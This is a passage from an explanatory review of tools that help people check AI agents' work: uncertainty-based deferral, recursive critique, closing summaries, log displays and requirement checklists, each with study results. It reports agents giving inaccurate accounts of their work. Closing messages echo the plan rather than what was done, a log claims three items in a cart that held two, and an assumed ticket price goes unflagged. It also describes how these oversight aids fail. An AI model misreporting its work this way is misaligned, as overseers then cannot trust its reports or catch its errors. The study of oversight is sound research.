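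Another option is to send people only the cases where an AI is unsure. In the fact-checking study, where people used the quoted evidence, this raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 91.3%. Across Xu and colleagues' more varied problems, the largest gain was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. On the deception problems, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right, so it could not be used to pick out the cases that needed a person.

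If a critique is too hard to judge, a person could judge a critique of the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that this may be easier because each level moves attention from specific details to general principles. That shift could be a drawback for agent runs, because the error may be a single wrong figure in a screenshot, and a rater thinking about general principles is unlikely to find it.

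A critique of a log gives the rater information from the parts they didn't read. An assistant that searches outside the log can also provide information the log doesn't contain, as the web searches did for the fact-checkers. For the migration, it could list the components actually installed on the new system. It can only forecast next month's invoices, unless it also runs a simulation.

### What a summary leaves out

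The most common aid is the agent's own closing message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logs of 5,851 real programming sessions. On average, a message referred to about one in eleven of the agent's actions. A language model standing in for a human reader could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log from the message alone.

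Summaries are meant to leave things out, and most of an agent's actions are routine, so two other findings are more worrying. Messages covered about the same share of the work whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a thin summary doesn't indicate a problem. And the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its message resembled the plan instead of the work. The comparison is rough because it reduces everything to types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. Still, a manager who reads only the message may get a description of the migration the agent planned instead of the one it carried out.

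Having a second model check the message doesn't necessarily fix this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model compare claims with the logs. They then checked 99 of the harder cases by hand and found no support for 37 of the 66 that the model had accepted. They drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

A clearer display of the full record helps people find things in it. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people factual questions about agent runs, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced. With a display that separated the types of activity, people answered 93% of questions correctly and took 90 seconds per question, compared with 80% and 145 seconds with an existing display. One score of 50% lowered the existing display's average. The researchers also told participants where to look, and nobody had to decide whether the agent had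 done a good job.

### When the aid repeats the agent's mistake

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people for that decision in three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants gave tasks to a web-browsing agent and checked its work using the ordinary display of steps and screenshots. One person believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a food order, but the cart held two. In another task, the agent had to compare the prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find it, and only three of the six people noticed.

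The second study compared three kinds of summary. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist also took the longest. People used each format on different tasks, so these figures are only roughly comparable. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, much like the rater in Rosset and colleagues' study who trusted methodical work. The flowchart may have done worst because it mainly shows the process.

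For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full record and tested it on 12 new people. Each person judged four answers with the checklist and four without, and half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% without the checklist and 77.1% with it, a difference of two correct verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers both with and without the checklist, so it didn't help them catch more errors. The improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

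The checklist made people quicker to spot the errors they caught, at 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the checklist, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 without it.

One likely reason is that the researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays.

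The list of assumptions was more promising. Participants valued it because it showed choices the agent had made without asking, such as which ticket price to use. For the migration, the list might include the fact that the new system stores times in a different time zone. That would draw the manager's attention to a line in the middle of the log, but she would still have to know how the billing program reads those times. The list would not reveal the failed component if the agent's record didn't mention it. To reveal that, the aid has to check something the agent didn't write, as the person with the food order could have done by opening the cart and counting.
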